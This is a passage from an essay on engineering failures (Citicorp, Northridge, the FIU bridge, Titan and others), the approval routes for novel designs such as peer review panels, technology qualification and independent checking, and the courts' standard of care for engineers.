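Moisseiff could have known about risks that his equations left out. Wind had wrecked the deck of the Wheeling suspension bridge in 1854, and the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which opened in 1939 with similar girders, was already moving noticeably. The investigators concluded that engineers had not realised that forces known to destroy short, light bridges could also threaten one as large as Tacoma Narrows. Before construction, one reviewer, Theodore Condron, objected that the deck was unusually narrow for its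 length and suggested widening it. He had no theory of twisting to support his concern, and Moisseiff's view prevailed because of his reputation.

### The Citicorp tower, 1978

The usual account of the Citicorp tower in New York comes from *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a New Yorker article that made the case a standard part of engineering ethics courses. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the 59-storey tower on four nine-storey legs, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Forty-eight diagonal braces, arranged in large V shapes, carried loads to the legs.

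The city's code required engineers to consider only winds blowing straight at a face. In June 1978, a year after the building was completed, a student called to ask about the odd position of the legs. The call prompted LeMessurier to calculate the effect of quartering winds, which strike a corner and press on two faces at once. He found that they increased the force in half the braces by 40%.

That alone would not have been dangerous, but he had learned a few weeks earlier that his New York office had let the steel contractor bolt the braces together instead of welding them, and the engineers who sized the bolts had allowed only for face winds. A bolted joint resists the tension from the wind minus the compression from the building's weight, and the weight stays the same however hard the wind blows. If the wind pulls with 100 units and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the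 wind's pull rises by 40% to 140, the bolts must carry 65, an increase of 160%. Morgenstern reports these percentages, but the units are only an illustration. The team had also classed the braces as trusses rather than columns, which exempted the joints from a standard safety margin.

LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, would occur about once every sixteen years, which is nearly an even chance within a decade. A 410-ton block of concrete near the top, installed to reduce swaying, would lengthen the interval to 55 years, but only while it had electricity. He told the owner and then the city. From August to October, welders worked at night attaching steel plates five centimetres thick over more than 200 joints, while the Red Cross and the police prepared to evacuate the neighbourhood. The bank's press release quoted its engineers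 as saying there was "no danger".

Park and colleagues, all at NIST, later questioned whether quartering winds were the problem. They lacked a complete set of the tower's drawings, so they designed a similar 238-metre building and applied wind pressures that a Japanese university had measured on a square model. Face winds put more load on the legs, up to 104 meganewtons compared with 74 for quartering winds. The most heavily loaded of the braces they checked reached 82% of its capacity in a face wind and 61% in a quartering wind. The model stood in open terrain and lacked the tower's sloping crown, and they could not say how the neighbouring buildings would change the result.

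Duthinh later obtained the 1975 wind-tunnel results for the Citicorp tower. He reports in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* that the tests included the surrounding buildings and that face winds again produced a larger overturning effect than corner winds. He thinks LeMessurier split the corner wind into two face winds and added their effects as if both peaked at the same instant, although gusts on adjacent faces do not. According to LeMessurier's 1995 lecture on the case, this addition doubled the force in some braces. Morgenstern's figure of 40% suggests a milder version of the same sum, because a force at 45 degrees has a component of about 0.71 along each axis, and the two add up to 1.41.

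Duthinh makes a good case that the demand on the braces was overstated. He also cites a current American rule that applies winds along both axes at once, each at 75% of its separate value. This supports him less, because a brace that both winds loaded equally would still carry 1.5 times the force from one. The new analysis also does not settle whether the repairs were necessary, because Park and colleagues checked the steel members but not the bolted joints, which the missing safety margin would have weakened in any wind. Morgenstern reports that the wind-tunnel experts LeMessurier consulted in 1978 thought the real increase could exceed 40%. Their leader, Alan Davenport, had developed methods for handling randomness in wind loads, so Duthinh finds it surprising that LeMessurier consulted him and still based the decision to repair on the simple addition.

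It is also unclear what a careful designer of the early 1970s should have done. NIST repeats that the 1970 code required designers to consider only face winds. Penn State's *Citicorp Center*, a case study that draws on the architecture professor Eugene Kremer, holds that competent designers of tall buildings already considered quartering winds by then, whatever the code required. LeMessurier claimed in his confidential report that neither textbooks nor teachers generally discussed them for ordinary rectangular buildings. But Citicorp Center was not an ordinary rectangular building, and the wind tunnel had supplied measurements for every ten degrees of wind direction. Computers of the time could not track the force in each brace from moment to moment, but the team could have made a rough check at 45 degrees before construction, as LeMessurier did afterwards.

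LeMessurier could more easily have known about the change to bolts, since his own New York office had approved it in 1974, but he said nobody consulted him. A member of the partner firm in New York held LeMessurier's firm responsible for the change, according to ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a recent book on the case. In either account, LeMessurier, who best understood the bracing, did not know how the contractor had joined it.

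The discovery depended largely on luck. In *Citicorp Building*, Lee DeCarolis identifies himself as the student who telephoned. He was a first-year architecture student who knew nothing about quartering winds and called because his professor disliked the position of the legs. Other engineers learned nothing from the episode for 17 years. Engineers Ireland has pointed out that LeMessurier did not try to have the city's code changed. He also released neither his report nor the wind-tunnel tests. Publishing them would have warned designers of other towers if he was right about the danger, or let someone correct him decades earlier if he was wrong.

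### Northridge, 1994

At Citicorp, the code did not cover one of the loads. In contrast, the code prescribed the connection used in the steel frames that cracked in the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles on 17 January 1994.

A steel moment frame resists sideways forces through rigid joints between its beams and columns, which leaves the floors free of diagonal braces. Engineers expected the beams to absorb the energy of a strong earthquake by bending permanently near the joints without breaking. Because of this expected ductility, codes let them design the frames for a fraction of the force that a frame would have to resist to stay undamaged. From the mid-1980s the Uniform Building Code accepted one connection as adequate, with the beam's top and bottom flanges welded to the column and the web between them bolted. An engineer who preferred a different connection had to design it for 125%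 of the beam's strength, which made the standard connection the easy choice.

Few people noticed the damage at first, because many of the cracked buildings looked normal from outside. STRUCTURE magazine's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* describes workers who returned to a building site and saw cracks in the exposed steel. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an inspecting engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Hamburger (2000), in *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction*, reports that about a third of the almost 200 buildings that owners had to inspect under a Los Angeles ordinance had real earthquake damage, and that some 30 buildings accounted for more than 90% of it. Early reports had suggested that nearly every such building was damaged. None collapsed, and the frames met the code's basic aim of protecting life. But some joints broke before the steel had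 bent much, so the assumption that justified the low design forces was wrong.

Laboratories had been producing similar fractures for 25 years. Reis and Bonowitz reviewed the published tests. In the table, rotation means the permanent bending at the joint. Engineers were counting on roughly 0.015 to 0.02 radians of rotation.

| Year of tests | Specimens | Deepest beam | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
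|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 24 | 20 cm | Good ductility, then frequent fractures in or near the welds | Very reliable, but extrapolate to other beams with caution |
| 1972–73 | 8 | 61 cm | Four of the five with bolted webs broke abruptly | Excellent ductility overall |
| 1985 | 8 | 46 cm | Only two stayed ductile to the end | The tests confirmed the design |
| 1987–88 | 18 | 53 cm | Only four of eight typical joints exceeded 0.01 radians | Weld fractures are particularly dangerous |
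| 1993 | 8 | 61 cm | Only one reached 0.015 radians | The profession should review the connection |

Researchers tended to blame bad test results on poor workmanship, even though builders in the field might do no better. Meanwhile, construction practice moved away from the test conditions. Labour became expensive, so designers used fewer rigid joints and much larger beams. Welders switched to a faster process whose most common wire had no specified resistance to cracking. Mills began to deliver steel stronger than designers had ordered, which left the weld as the weaker part. Design software trimmed the frames until they just met the code, and it did not analyse the connections.

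An engineer who sealed one of these frames in 1990 could have looked up all the tests except the last. The most useful warning in them was the size of the specimens. No laboratory had tested a beam deeper than 61 centimetres, while many of the joints that broke at Northridge held beams of 76 to 91 centimetres. Two authors had cautioned against untested sizes as early as 1972. Even without predicting brittle fracture, the engineer could have seen that the tests did not cover the building.

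Still, an engineer would have needed unusual independence to act on this. The code approved the connection, colleagues used it everywhere, and most of the papers reached encouraging conclusions. When the researchers who ran the 1993 tests first suggested that ordinary welding might be at fault, a prominent welding expert called their assumption "wrong and very much out of line". Their full results appeared a month before the earthquake. Reis and Bonowitz assigned responsibility to everyone who had endorsed the frames, including the researchers. Egor Popov, who had led many of the tests, later blamed himself for not being "sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

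An emergency code change in 1994 withdrew approval of the standard connection for steel moment frames. The federal government paid for a six-year, $12 million research programme that included more than 120 full-scale tests, and its final recommendations came out in 2000. In the years between, engineers could no longer copy a joint from the code and had to show by test that their proposed joint could survive repeated bending.

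## How a design that no code covers gets approved

Engineers who use a new material, invent a structural form or dig in ground that nobody can fully survey have to produce the evidence that a code would otherwise supply, and someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Designers of steel frames were in much the same position after the Northridge earthquake.

### The clause on alternative materials and methods

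A clause in the International Building Code lets a building official approve alternatives that the code does not describe. The official must first find that the design is satisfactory, complies with the intent of the code, and is "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes in strength, fire resistance, durability, safety and other respects. The 2015 wording appears in *Alternative materials*, a page from SBCA, an American trade association for makers of structural components. Engineers know the clause as section 104.11, although it became 104.2.3 in the 2024 edition.

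The applicant names the rule the design departs from and submits calculations and test reports. For a product that many builders will use, the manufacturer often pays an evaluation service to review the tests and publish a report, so that each official doesn't have to repeat the review. The official can demand more tests. Where no recognised test standard exists, the official must also approve the test procedure, and the laboratory must be one the official accepts, according to WABO.

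This is a lot to ask of a local official. Surfside's building department could not recalculate an ordinary concrete tower in 1979, and a department like that would have to judge an unfamiliar material and a newly devised test. The official also needs something to compare the design with, which is easy to find for a new kind of bolt that replaces an old one but hard to find for a new kind of building. Enclosed shopping malls, for example, needed approval as alternative designs until 1982, according to training slides from the Montana Department of Labor & Industry.

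### How tall timber buildings entered the code

Tall timber buildings went through this process recently enough that every step can be traced. Cross-laminated timber is a thick panel of boards glued in layers, with the grain of each layer at right angles to the next. The International Building Code recognised the panels in 2015 but limited timber buildings to about six storeys, mainly because of the risk of fire.

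Anyone who wanted to build higher had to get each city's approval separately. The developers of Framework, a planned 12-storey tower in Portland, Oregon, tested its parts for fire and earthquake resistance and got a permit in 2017. They never built it because costs rose too far. Others could use the test results as evidence, but the permit applied only to Framework.

Meanwhile the code's publisher had set up a committee on tall wood buildings. In 2017 researchers burned furnished, full-size apartments in a federal fire laboratory, varying how much timber they left exposed. Earlier fires in test rooms had unexpectedly shown that the glue could soften and let charred layers fall off, exposing fresh wood that fed the fire again after it had begun to die down. The product standard therefore changed in 2018 to require glue that holds in a fire. The 2021 building code then allowed timber buildings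 of up to 18 storeys if non-combustible boards cover all the timber, and up to nine with much of it exposed.

The code now covers timber towers of up to 18 storeys, so an engineer who designs a 15-storey one can look up the required fire protection, and a plan reviewer can check it. Taller towers still need case-by-case approval. The designers of the 25-storey Ascent tower in Milwaukee, which opened in 2022, had to negotiate with the city and submit their own fire tests.

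### Performance-based design and the review panel

In regions with strong earthquakes, American rules limit towers that rely on concrete core walls alone to about 73 metres. Developers on the west coast wanted taller towers without bulky frames around the windows. Their engineers set aside the height rule and tried to show directly how the building would behave, an approach called performance-based design.

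The engineer first writes down the goals. The building should suffer little damage in an earthquake that occurs about once every 43 years and stay standing in a very rare one. The engineer then builds a computer model in which concrete can crack and steel can stretch permanently, and simulates its response to a set of recorded earthquakes, commonly eleven. One widely used guideline limits the average sideways movement between floors in the very rare earthquake to 3% of the storey height, which is 9 centimetres in a 3-metre storey.

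A panel of outside experts reviews a design that no code covers. The panel usually includes a practising structural engineer, a professor and a specialist in earthquake hazards. The panel and the designer agree on the goals and methods before the main analysis begins, and a written log records the panel's comments and the designer's answers. The panel advises the building official, who grants the permit. The engineer of record still seals the design.

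A panel that starts early can object to an assumption while it is still easy to change, unlike a reviewer who receives finished drawings. But reviewers and designers in a small field tend to trust the same software and laboratory tests. A panel of leading experts on steel frames would probably have approved the standard joint before joints of that kind fractured in the Northridge earthquake.

A panel can also miss problems outside its members' specialities. Two structural engineers reviewed the design of San Francisco's 58-storey Millennium Tower, which opened in 2009. By 2016 the tower had sunk about 40 centimetres and was leaning. Public hearings established that no independent soil specialist had reviewed the foundations. The city has since asked for such a specialist to review tall buildings.

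### Technology qualification

Offshore oil companies buy equipment that must work for decades on a seabed where nobody can easily repair it. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore installations, publishes DNV-RP-A203, a procedure for new equipment of this kind. It is a recommended practice, so companies follow it by choice or because a contract requires it.

The team starts by writing down what the equipment must do, for how long and under what conditions. It then divides the equipment into parts and rates the novelty of each from 1 to 4. A proven valve in familiar conditions gets a 1 and needs only the usual checks, while an unproven valve in unfamiliar conditions gets a 4. For every part rated above 1, specialists list the ways it could fail and rank them by likelihood and consequence. The team then plans and carries out tests or analyses for each serious failure mode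 and compares the results with the original requirements. If a part falls short, the team can redesign it or restrict its use, for example to shallower water. The company that will operate the equipment usually makes the final decision, often with a statement from DNV or another outside body.

Testing alone rarely shows that a failure is very unlikely. If $n$ identical prototypes all survive a test, the highest failure probability still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

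$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about $3/n$ for large $n$. Ten survivors out of ten leave room for a failure probability of 26%, and getting below 1% takes about 300. Engineers get around this by testing at loads well above those in service and by using physics to relate the two. That works only if they have understood how the part fails.

The list of failure modes is therefore the most important document, and its contents depend on who writes it. A careful team working on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1938 would have listed sideways wind pressure and tested for it. The team might well have left out the twisting that destroyed the bridge, unless someone had remembered the 1854 collapse of the Wheeling Suspension Bridge.

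### The observational method

Engineers who build tunnels and deep basements never see most of the soil they rely on. Designing for the worst soil that could be there usually wastes money. Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer, described an alternative in a 1969 lecture. The engineer designs for the most probable conditions, works out how the ground would behave in the worst credible ones, and measures during construction to find out which are present. Before digging starts, the engineer must have a response ready for every foreseeable bad reading.

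Suppose a basement wall may move 40 millimetres before it damages the house next door. Surveyors measure it once a day, and the contractor needs three days to install extra props. If the wall moves 2 millimetres a day, the trigger for ordering the props can be no higher than

$$40 - 2 \times (1 + 3) = 32 \text{ mm}.$$

If the movement accelerates to 4 millimetres a day, the trigger has to drop to 24 millimetres. (These figures are illustrative.) The client and any public authority approve the predicted range, the triggers and the fallback in advance. After that, people on site make the decisions, and they may have to stop expensive work because a measurement has reached a trigger.

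Engineers who monitor a structure can be tempted to raise the limit on its movement when it moves more than predicted. At Nicoll Highway in Singapore, the walls of a deep excavation for a railway did so, and the contractor's engineers repeatedly recalculated and raised the permitted movement. The excavation collapsed on 20 April 2004, killing four people. The official inquiry found that the design had overestimated the strength of the soft clay and that the steel connections holding the props were too weak.

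Peck's method also requires warning signs before a failure. Soft ground often creeps for days before it gives way, while a weld or an overloaded concrete joint may break with hardly any further movement. A structure that can fail this suddenly may have no safe trigger value.

### Independent checking after the box-girder collapses

All these routes depend on someone other than the designer looking for mistakes. Britain made such checks systematic after a series of box girder bridge collapses. A box girder is a long hollow beam welded from steel plates. The plates are thin for their size, so they can buckle, and the danger is often greatest while the bridge is partly built.

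On 2 June 1970 builders at Milford Haven in Wales were extending a span of a box girder bridge out from its pier when the steel plate above the support buckled. Four people died. On 15 October a span of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne fell and killed 35. The builders had assembled that span in two halves, side by side, and one half stood about 11 centimetres higher than the other. They pressed the higher half down with concrete blocks, which buckled a plate, and the span collapsed when they undid bolts to flatten the buckle. The same British firm, Freeman Fox & Partners, had designed both bridges. A third box girder bridge collapsed at Koblenz in West Germany in November 1971, killing 13.

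The British government appointed a committee under Alec Merrison, a physicist who ran the University of Bristol. The committee wrote new design rules, including limits on how far a plate could deviate from flat, and set conditions for continuing work on the bridges then under construction. Independent engineers had to check both the permanent design and the contractor's method of erection, including its temporary supports. The check on the erection method was probably more important, because erection methods had played a large part in the collapses and nobody outside the project had been required to review them. The designer and the contractor also had to agree in writing who was responsible for what, and both had to keep qualified supervisors on site.

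British highway authorities turned this into a graded system that still applies. The more unusual the structure, the further removed the checker must be from the designer:

| Category | Typical structure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Minor or simple structures | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Structures of moderate complexity | A separate team, which may belong to the same firm |
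| 3 | Unconventional designs, or spans above 50 metres | A team from a different firm |

Before detailed design begins, the designer and the authority sign an approval in principle, which fixes the category, the loads, the methods of analysis and any departures from the standards. In the higher categories, the checkers do their own calculations without seeing the designer's. The design and checking teams then sign certificates.

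The most quoted evidence for checking is a 1976 study by Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider of ETH Zurich, which covered about 800 cases of structural damage and failure. They judged that in about a third of cases, the next person to handle the documents would have found the error in time by reading carefully. Additional checks would have caught more than half of the errors, and roughly one in eight would have escaped both.

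These figures are judgements made after the event, when everyone knew where to look, so they probably overstate how many errors checkers would have caught. The sample also includes only errors that led to damage, not those that checkers caught, so the study cannot show how often real checks succeed. It does give good reason to think that an ordinarily competent engineer could have caught most of the damaging errors. That fits the cases described so far, few of which required knowledge that nobody had.

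### The Florida International University bridge, 2018

An outside check of a Florida footbridge's design left out the part that later broke. FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge for a university, to cross an eight-lane road in Miami. It was a concrete truss with a single row of diagonals down the middle. In its federal accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the NTSB found no other bridge like it. The builders cast the 53-metre main span beside the road and moved it into place on 10 March 2018, and it fell five days later.

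The national bridge code did cover the joint that failed, although it gave no guidance on concrete trusses as a whole. The last diagonal at the north end leaned against the deck and pushed outwards, towards the end of the bridge. The builders had cast it on concrete that had already hardened, so the two could slide apart along the surface between them. The code gives the strength of such a joint as

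$$V = \phi\,[\,cA_c + \mu\,(A_s f_y + P)\,].$$

Here $c$ is the adhesion between the surfaces, $A_c$ is their area and $\mu$ is a friction factor. $A_s$ is the area of steel bars crossing the joint, $f_y$ is the strength of that steel and $P$ is the permanent force pressing the surfaces together. The resistance factor $\phi$ is 0.9. FIGG set $c$ to zero and $\mu$ to 1, so the strength came entirely from the bars and the pressing force.

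FIGG underestimated the load on the joint, designing for less than 4.4 meganewtons (MN). After the collapse, four specialists at the Federal Highway Administration, each using different software, calculated between 8.0 and 8.2 MN. One of FIGG's computer models had given about 8.9 MN, but the firm used results from other models, and investigators could not find out why.

The other error was in $P$. Weight normally adds to the load a structure must resist, so designers increase it by 25% in their calculations to be safe. In this joint weight helps by pressing the surfaces together, so a cautious designer would count only 90% of it. FIGG applied the 25% increase here too, and it also counted the weight of pedestrians. The code didn't explicitly require the 90% factor for this kind of joint, but it did limit $P$ to permanent forces, which exclude pedestrians' weight.

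As a result, the drawings showed eight bars with a total area of 31 square centimetres, which contribute about 1.3 MN. By the Highway Administration's calculation, the joint needed another 84 square centimetres, or about 3.5 MN more. The load factors and the reliability index behind them could not make up for errors of this size. By the same calculation, the joint at the other end of the span was even more overloaded relative to its strength, but it held because the concrete around it happened to be thicker.

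#### What the reviewer left out

Florida required unusual bridges to have an independent review that used different programs from the designer's. FIGG had planned to have another of its offices do the review, but in June 2016 the state's transport department insisted on a separate firm, and FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering company, first asked for $110,000 and ten weeks. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

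Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in its members. He did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, and the bridge collapsed during one of those stages. He told investigators that he had suggested checking the joints but that the budget and time for it were never agreed. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope of work in the contract. The firm still sent signed and sealed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they met the requirements.

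Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job under the state's rules, which required at least three engineers with five years' experience of complex concrete bridges. The state had rejected its application in 2013, but a processing error put the firm on the state's online list of qualified reviewers, and neither FIGG nor the state checked further. Florida's manual did not explicitly require reviewers to check every joint, and investigators thought such a requirement might have prevented the collapse.

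That seems right, and perhaps too cautious. Four people working separately got answers within about 2% of each other, so a reviewer who had calculated the force on this joint would almost certainly have seen that FIGG's figure was about half what it should have been. But the designer chose the reviewer, bargained over the price and set the deadline, which made such a check less likely. In Germany, by contrast, a licensed checking engineer reviews the structure of most large buildings for the permit authority, and the fee follows an official scale.

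#### The cracks

There were plenty of warning signs. On 24 February, when workers removed the supports under the new span, they heard a loud crack and found that the concrete had cracked at the joint. After the move on 10 March, they followed the plans and released two steel rods that had squeezed the last diagonal during transport. The cracks then grew quickly, eventually becoming more than 40 times as wide as the 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

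The contractor, MCM, sent FIGG photographs on 12 March and called some of the cracks "rather large". FIGG answered the next day that the cracks were not a safety issue. Its engineer of record left the same message on a state official's voicemail. FIGG proposed tightening the rods again, reasoning that the cracks had been smaller when the rods were tight. But the diagonal sloped at only 32 degrees, so tightening the rods added about 1.6 units of force pushing the joint outwards for every unit pressing it together ($1/\tan 32^\circ \approx 1.6$).

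On the morning of 15 March, FIGG presented its plan to the university, the state, MCM and the inspection firm Bolton, Perez. Someone at the meeting asked for another engineer to review the repairs first. FIGG did not think the rods needed this review, because it believed that tightening them only returned the bridge to an earlier condition. But cracked concrete doesn't return to its earlier condition, and investigators concluded that the work was a design change that needed an independent review and an engineer's seal.

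The crew tightened the rods that day in small steps. FIGG had told them to watch the cracks and stop if they grew. This resembles the observational method, but there was no fallback plan and no time to use one. An inspector on the deck did not see the cracks grow. Just after the crew finished, at about 1:46 p.m., the span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. Five people in vehicles and one worker died, and ten others were injured.

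Everyone at that meeting knew about the cracks, and nobody proposed closing the road. MCM and FIGG knew how to ask for a closure, because they had arranged one for moving the span. The inspection firm could have worked with the university and the state to close the road. But the university had no licensed engineers of its own, and the engineer of record had told everyone the bridge was safe. The others seem to have treated his opinion as final, although the cracks were evidence that his design was wrong. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary on the federal findings by a committee of forensic engineers, stresses the need to define roles when one contract covers both design and construction.

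#### The sanctions

The federal workplace safety agency cited five companies, with fines totalling $86,658, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Fines Contractors $86K Over Miami Bridge Collapse* (2018). A much heavier penalty came in 2020, when the Federal Highway Administration suspended FIGG and W. Denney Pate, its engineer in charge of the bridge, from federally funded projects and proposed a ten-year ban. FIGG and Pate asked a court to block the suspension, but the judge refused, according to ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*.

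The ban on the firm took effect in 2021 and runs until 2029. In 2023 the agency proposed extending it to the firm's owner, Linda Figg, and nine affiliated companies. They sued, arguing that the agency had no evidence linking them to the accident (CBS News, *FIU bridge collapse leads to legal fight*). The case reached a federal appeals court in April 2026 (docket on Justia, *Linda Figg, et al v. Federal Highway Administration, et al*, 2026). The replacement bridge should open in the first half of 2027, according to Luzula's (2026) *Awaited FIU pedestrian bridge due for April use*.

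Florida also changed its law in 2019, so the state's transport department must now review the design of any such project on, over or under its roads.

### Titan: declining outside review

The Florida designers had to hire a reviewer, but OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, chose to do without one. Its submersible Titan had a hull of carbon fibre, a light material that other builders of deep-diving passenger craft had avoided. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on the way down, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive.

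Most passenger submersibles are "classed", meaning that a classification society such as DNV reviews the design against its rules, inspects the construction, witnesses tests and keeps inspecting the vessel in service. In a 2019 blog post explaining why Titan was not classed, OceanGate argued that bringing an outside body up to date on every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". It added that operator error causes most marine accidents and that classification does little to address it.

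The complaint about delay is partly fair, since a classification society has no ready-made rules for a new material and must work out with the builder what evidence would be enough. But most of the vessels behind the low number of mechanical accidents had been classed, so that record was poor evidence that a builder could skip classification. Classification had not stopped innovation either. In 2019 DNV certified the submersible Limiting Factor for repeated dives to the deepest point in the ocean, almost three times as deep as the Titanic. Its hull was titanium, which engineers understood far better than carbon fibre. A carbon-fibre hull would have needed more tests, and OceanGate had no evidence that made those tests unnecessary.

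OceanGate relied instead on microphones and strain gauges on the hull, which were supposed to warn the pilot of damage in time to surface. People aboard heard a loud bang at the end of a dive in July 2022, and the strain readings changed on later dives, but the company kept using the hull. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in October 2025 that the bang marked damage to the layers of carbon fibre, and that OceanGate had analysed its data wrongly and so did not realise that the hull had to come out of service. It also found that the company had tested the hull too little to know its real strength. Even a correct analysis would have helped only between dives, because a hull under such pressure can fail much faster than a submersible can rise.

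The U.S. Coast Guard had published its own findings that August, calling the deaths preventable and finding that Rush had ignored safety warnings, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. According to PortNews, the main causes were inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and the company's culture suppressed safety concerns. OceanGate had also left the submersible exposed to the weather between seasons, which probably weakened the hull further.

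The Coast Guard also blamed the rules. Authorities had been inconsistent in treating deep-diving craft as research vessels and had required insufficient documentation, according to Cruising World's *Coast Guard*. The Coast Guard report's 17 recommendations included Coast Guard reviews of dive plans and stronger protection for whistleblowers. An owner who puts up an untested building needs a permit from an official who can refuse it, but no official had to approve Titan before it carried passengers in international waters.

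## What courts expect of an engineer who designs something new

Anyone who sues a designer for negligence has to show that the designer fell below the standard of care and that this lapse caused the damage. Most suits over large collapses settle before trial, as Peck and Hoch point out, so judges have developed much of the law in smaller disputes about damp basements, leaking pipes and picnic shelters. An engineer who designs something new has to infer from those cases what a court would expect.

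### Reasonable skill without a promised result

The American rule goes back to *Coombs v. Beede* (1896), a dispute between an architect and the owner of a house in Maine. The state's supreme court compared the architect to a doctor or lawyer. It said that anyone who takes on such work implies that he has enough skill to do it "ordinarily and reasonably well" and will use it without neglect, but does not promise that the client will be satisfied. In 1915 the judges in *Cowles v. City of Minneapolis* applied the same duty to an engineer.

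Courts hold engineers to a fairly low standard. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, requires the skill that members of the profession in good standing commonly have. Its drafters added that a below-average engineer may still be competent.

Lawyers often cite the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978) for the modern version. The city had hired the architect Kenneth Walijarvi to extend its city hall, and during construction officials worried about damp in the basement. Walijarvi replied that his firm would "hereby guarantee" that, in its opinion, the design would keep the basement watertight, but that he could not vouch for the builder. Water got in, and the repairs were expensive. The city argued that the letter was a binding promise, and also that every architect implicitly promises a building fit for its purpose.

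The court rejected both arguments. The contract allowed amendments only in a document that both sides had signed, and the city had never submitted its own half of the correspondence as evidence. The judges also refused to find an implied promise, because they thought that even the best engineers could misjudge natural forces and that the client should bear the risk of errors nobody could have foreseen. The city could still try to prove that Walijarvi had been careless.

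### The argument over strict liability

The promise the city wanted would have amounted to strict liability, which means paying for harm even after taking every reasonable care. American law imposes it on companies that sell defective and unreasonably dangerous products. The judges thought architects were different, partly because they cannot test a building before selling it. Manufacturers can test their products, which is also an argument for exempting them from licensing. A buyer at the end of a long chain of distributors may also struggle to prove who was careless, but a client knows the architect personally.

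As a compromise, the city suggested applying strict liability only to routine tasks. The judges replied that the parties would then need expert witnesses to argue about which tasks were routine, and that a negligence claim already covers mistakes in simple work.

Peck and Hoch reported in 1985 that courts had unanimously refused to impose strict product liability on design engineers unless they also helped make or assemble the structure. Peck and Hoch agreed with the courts, partly because engineers do not control construction and do not have many customers among whom to spread the cost of a failure.

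Two student authors whom they cite had argued the opposite. One wrote that most owners assume the plans have no defects, and that the law should protect them from their own lack of foresight. The other thought that professionals who profit from their work should answer to the people it harms. This argument is strongest for passers-by, who never chose the engineer or agreed to take part in an experiment. The point about spreading costs also seems weak, since engineers can insure themselves and pass the premiums on to their clients. But an insurer has little basis for pricing the failure of a structure nobody has built before, so strict liability would probably be most expensive for new designs, which is a drawback to the extent that one wants people to try them.

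A few courts have moved towards holding designers to implied promises. In 1960 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court heard a case about a weaving mill where the roof's vapour barrier had failed. The owner had specified the mill's temperature and high humidity in the contract, and the court said that an architect implicitly warrants that the plans are reasonably fit for their intended use. The Kansas Supreme Court went further in 1984 and called engineering "an exact science", a description that roughly fits setting the height of a floor but hardly fits predicting how the floor will behave in an earthquake.

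### What complying with a code proves

An engineer who breaches an enacted building code can be found negligent on that basis alone. In *Burran v. Dambold* (1970), reinforced concrete picnic shelters did not comply with New Mexico's building code. A federal appeals court held that the engineer's failure to follow the code was negligence per se, meaning that the claimant did not have to prove separately what a careful engineer would have done. If no government has enacted the code, a breach is only evidence of negligence, which a jury can weigh with the other evidence.

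Complying with standards helps an engineer's defence less than breaching them harms it. Compliance is good evidence of ordinary skill, and for an ordinary building it may be all the engineer needs. According to *The duty of care in design*, a chapter in a legal textbook, most designers regard current standards as the state of the art that they are expected to apply, but judges do not always agree. In *Eames London Estates Ltd v North Hertfordshire DC and others*, as summarised by isurv, an architect had put a building partly on filled ground, which settled, and the foundations sank with it. He argued that he had found out what loading would satisfy the local authority, but the court held that this was no defence.

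The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs lost their tows in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. The tugs' owners argued that other tugs generally did not carry radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that a court, not the trade, decides what prudence requires. The same reasoning applies to engineers whose code lags behind published research. But the tug owners could have bought working radios, while a structural engineer may know that a code is out of date and still have no tested alternative.

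An engineer or contractor who promises a result can be liable even if the code they followed was wrong. The UK Supreme Court case *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017) concerned the foundations of an offshore wind farm. The contract required the builder to follow J101, a DNV standard, and to design the works for a service life of 20 years. J101 contained an error that overstated the strength of a key joint about tenfold, and the joints soon began to slip. The trial judge found that the builder had not been negligent, but it still had to pay for the repairs because it had promised a 20-year service life as well as compliance with J101.

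### The duty to keep up

Codes lag research by years, so courts have sometimes expected engineers to know more than the code. A Wyoming town hired an engineer to design a water main, which corroded and leaked because of electrolysis, an electrochemical reaction in the ground. A lower court dismissed the town's claim without a trial. In *Banner v. Town of Dayton* (1970), the state's supreme court reversed, noting that engineers commonly discussed electrolysis in their professional journals at the time.

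A court that expects engineers to read journals has to say how much of what they read they must use. Peck and Hoch proposed dividing engineering knowledge into four levels:

| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Research | New hypotheses and design ideas, mostly presented at specialist meetings |
| Open literature | Findings that a professional society has reviewed and published, but that other engineers may still dispute |
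| Professionally accepted | Findings that later articles have confirmed and nobody has effectively refuted |
| Undergraduate | The mechanics, design methods and manuals that every engineering graduate should know |

They think the traditional standard requires only undergraduate-level knowledge. They would raise it one level, requiring engineers to know and use whatever the profession has accepted, even if it isn't yet in a code or textbook. Engineers would not have to act on newly published research.

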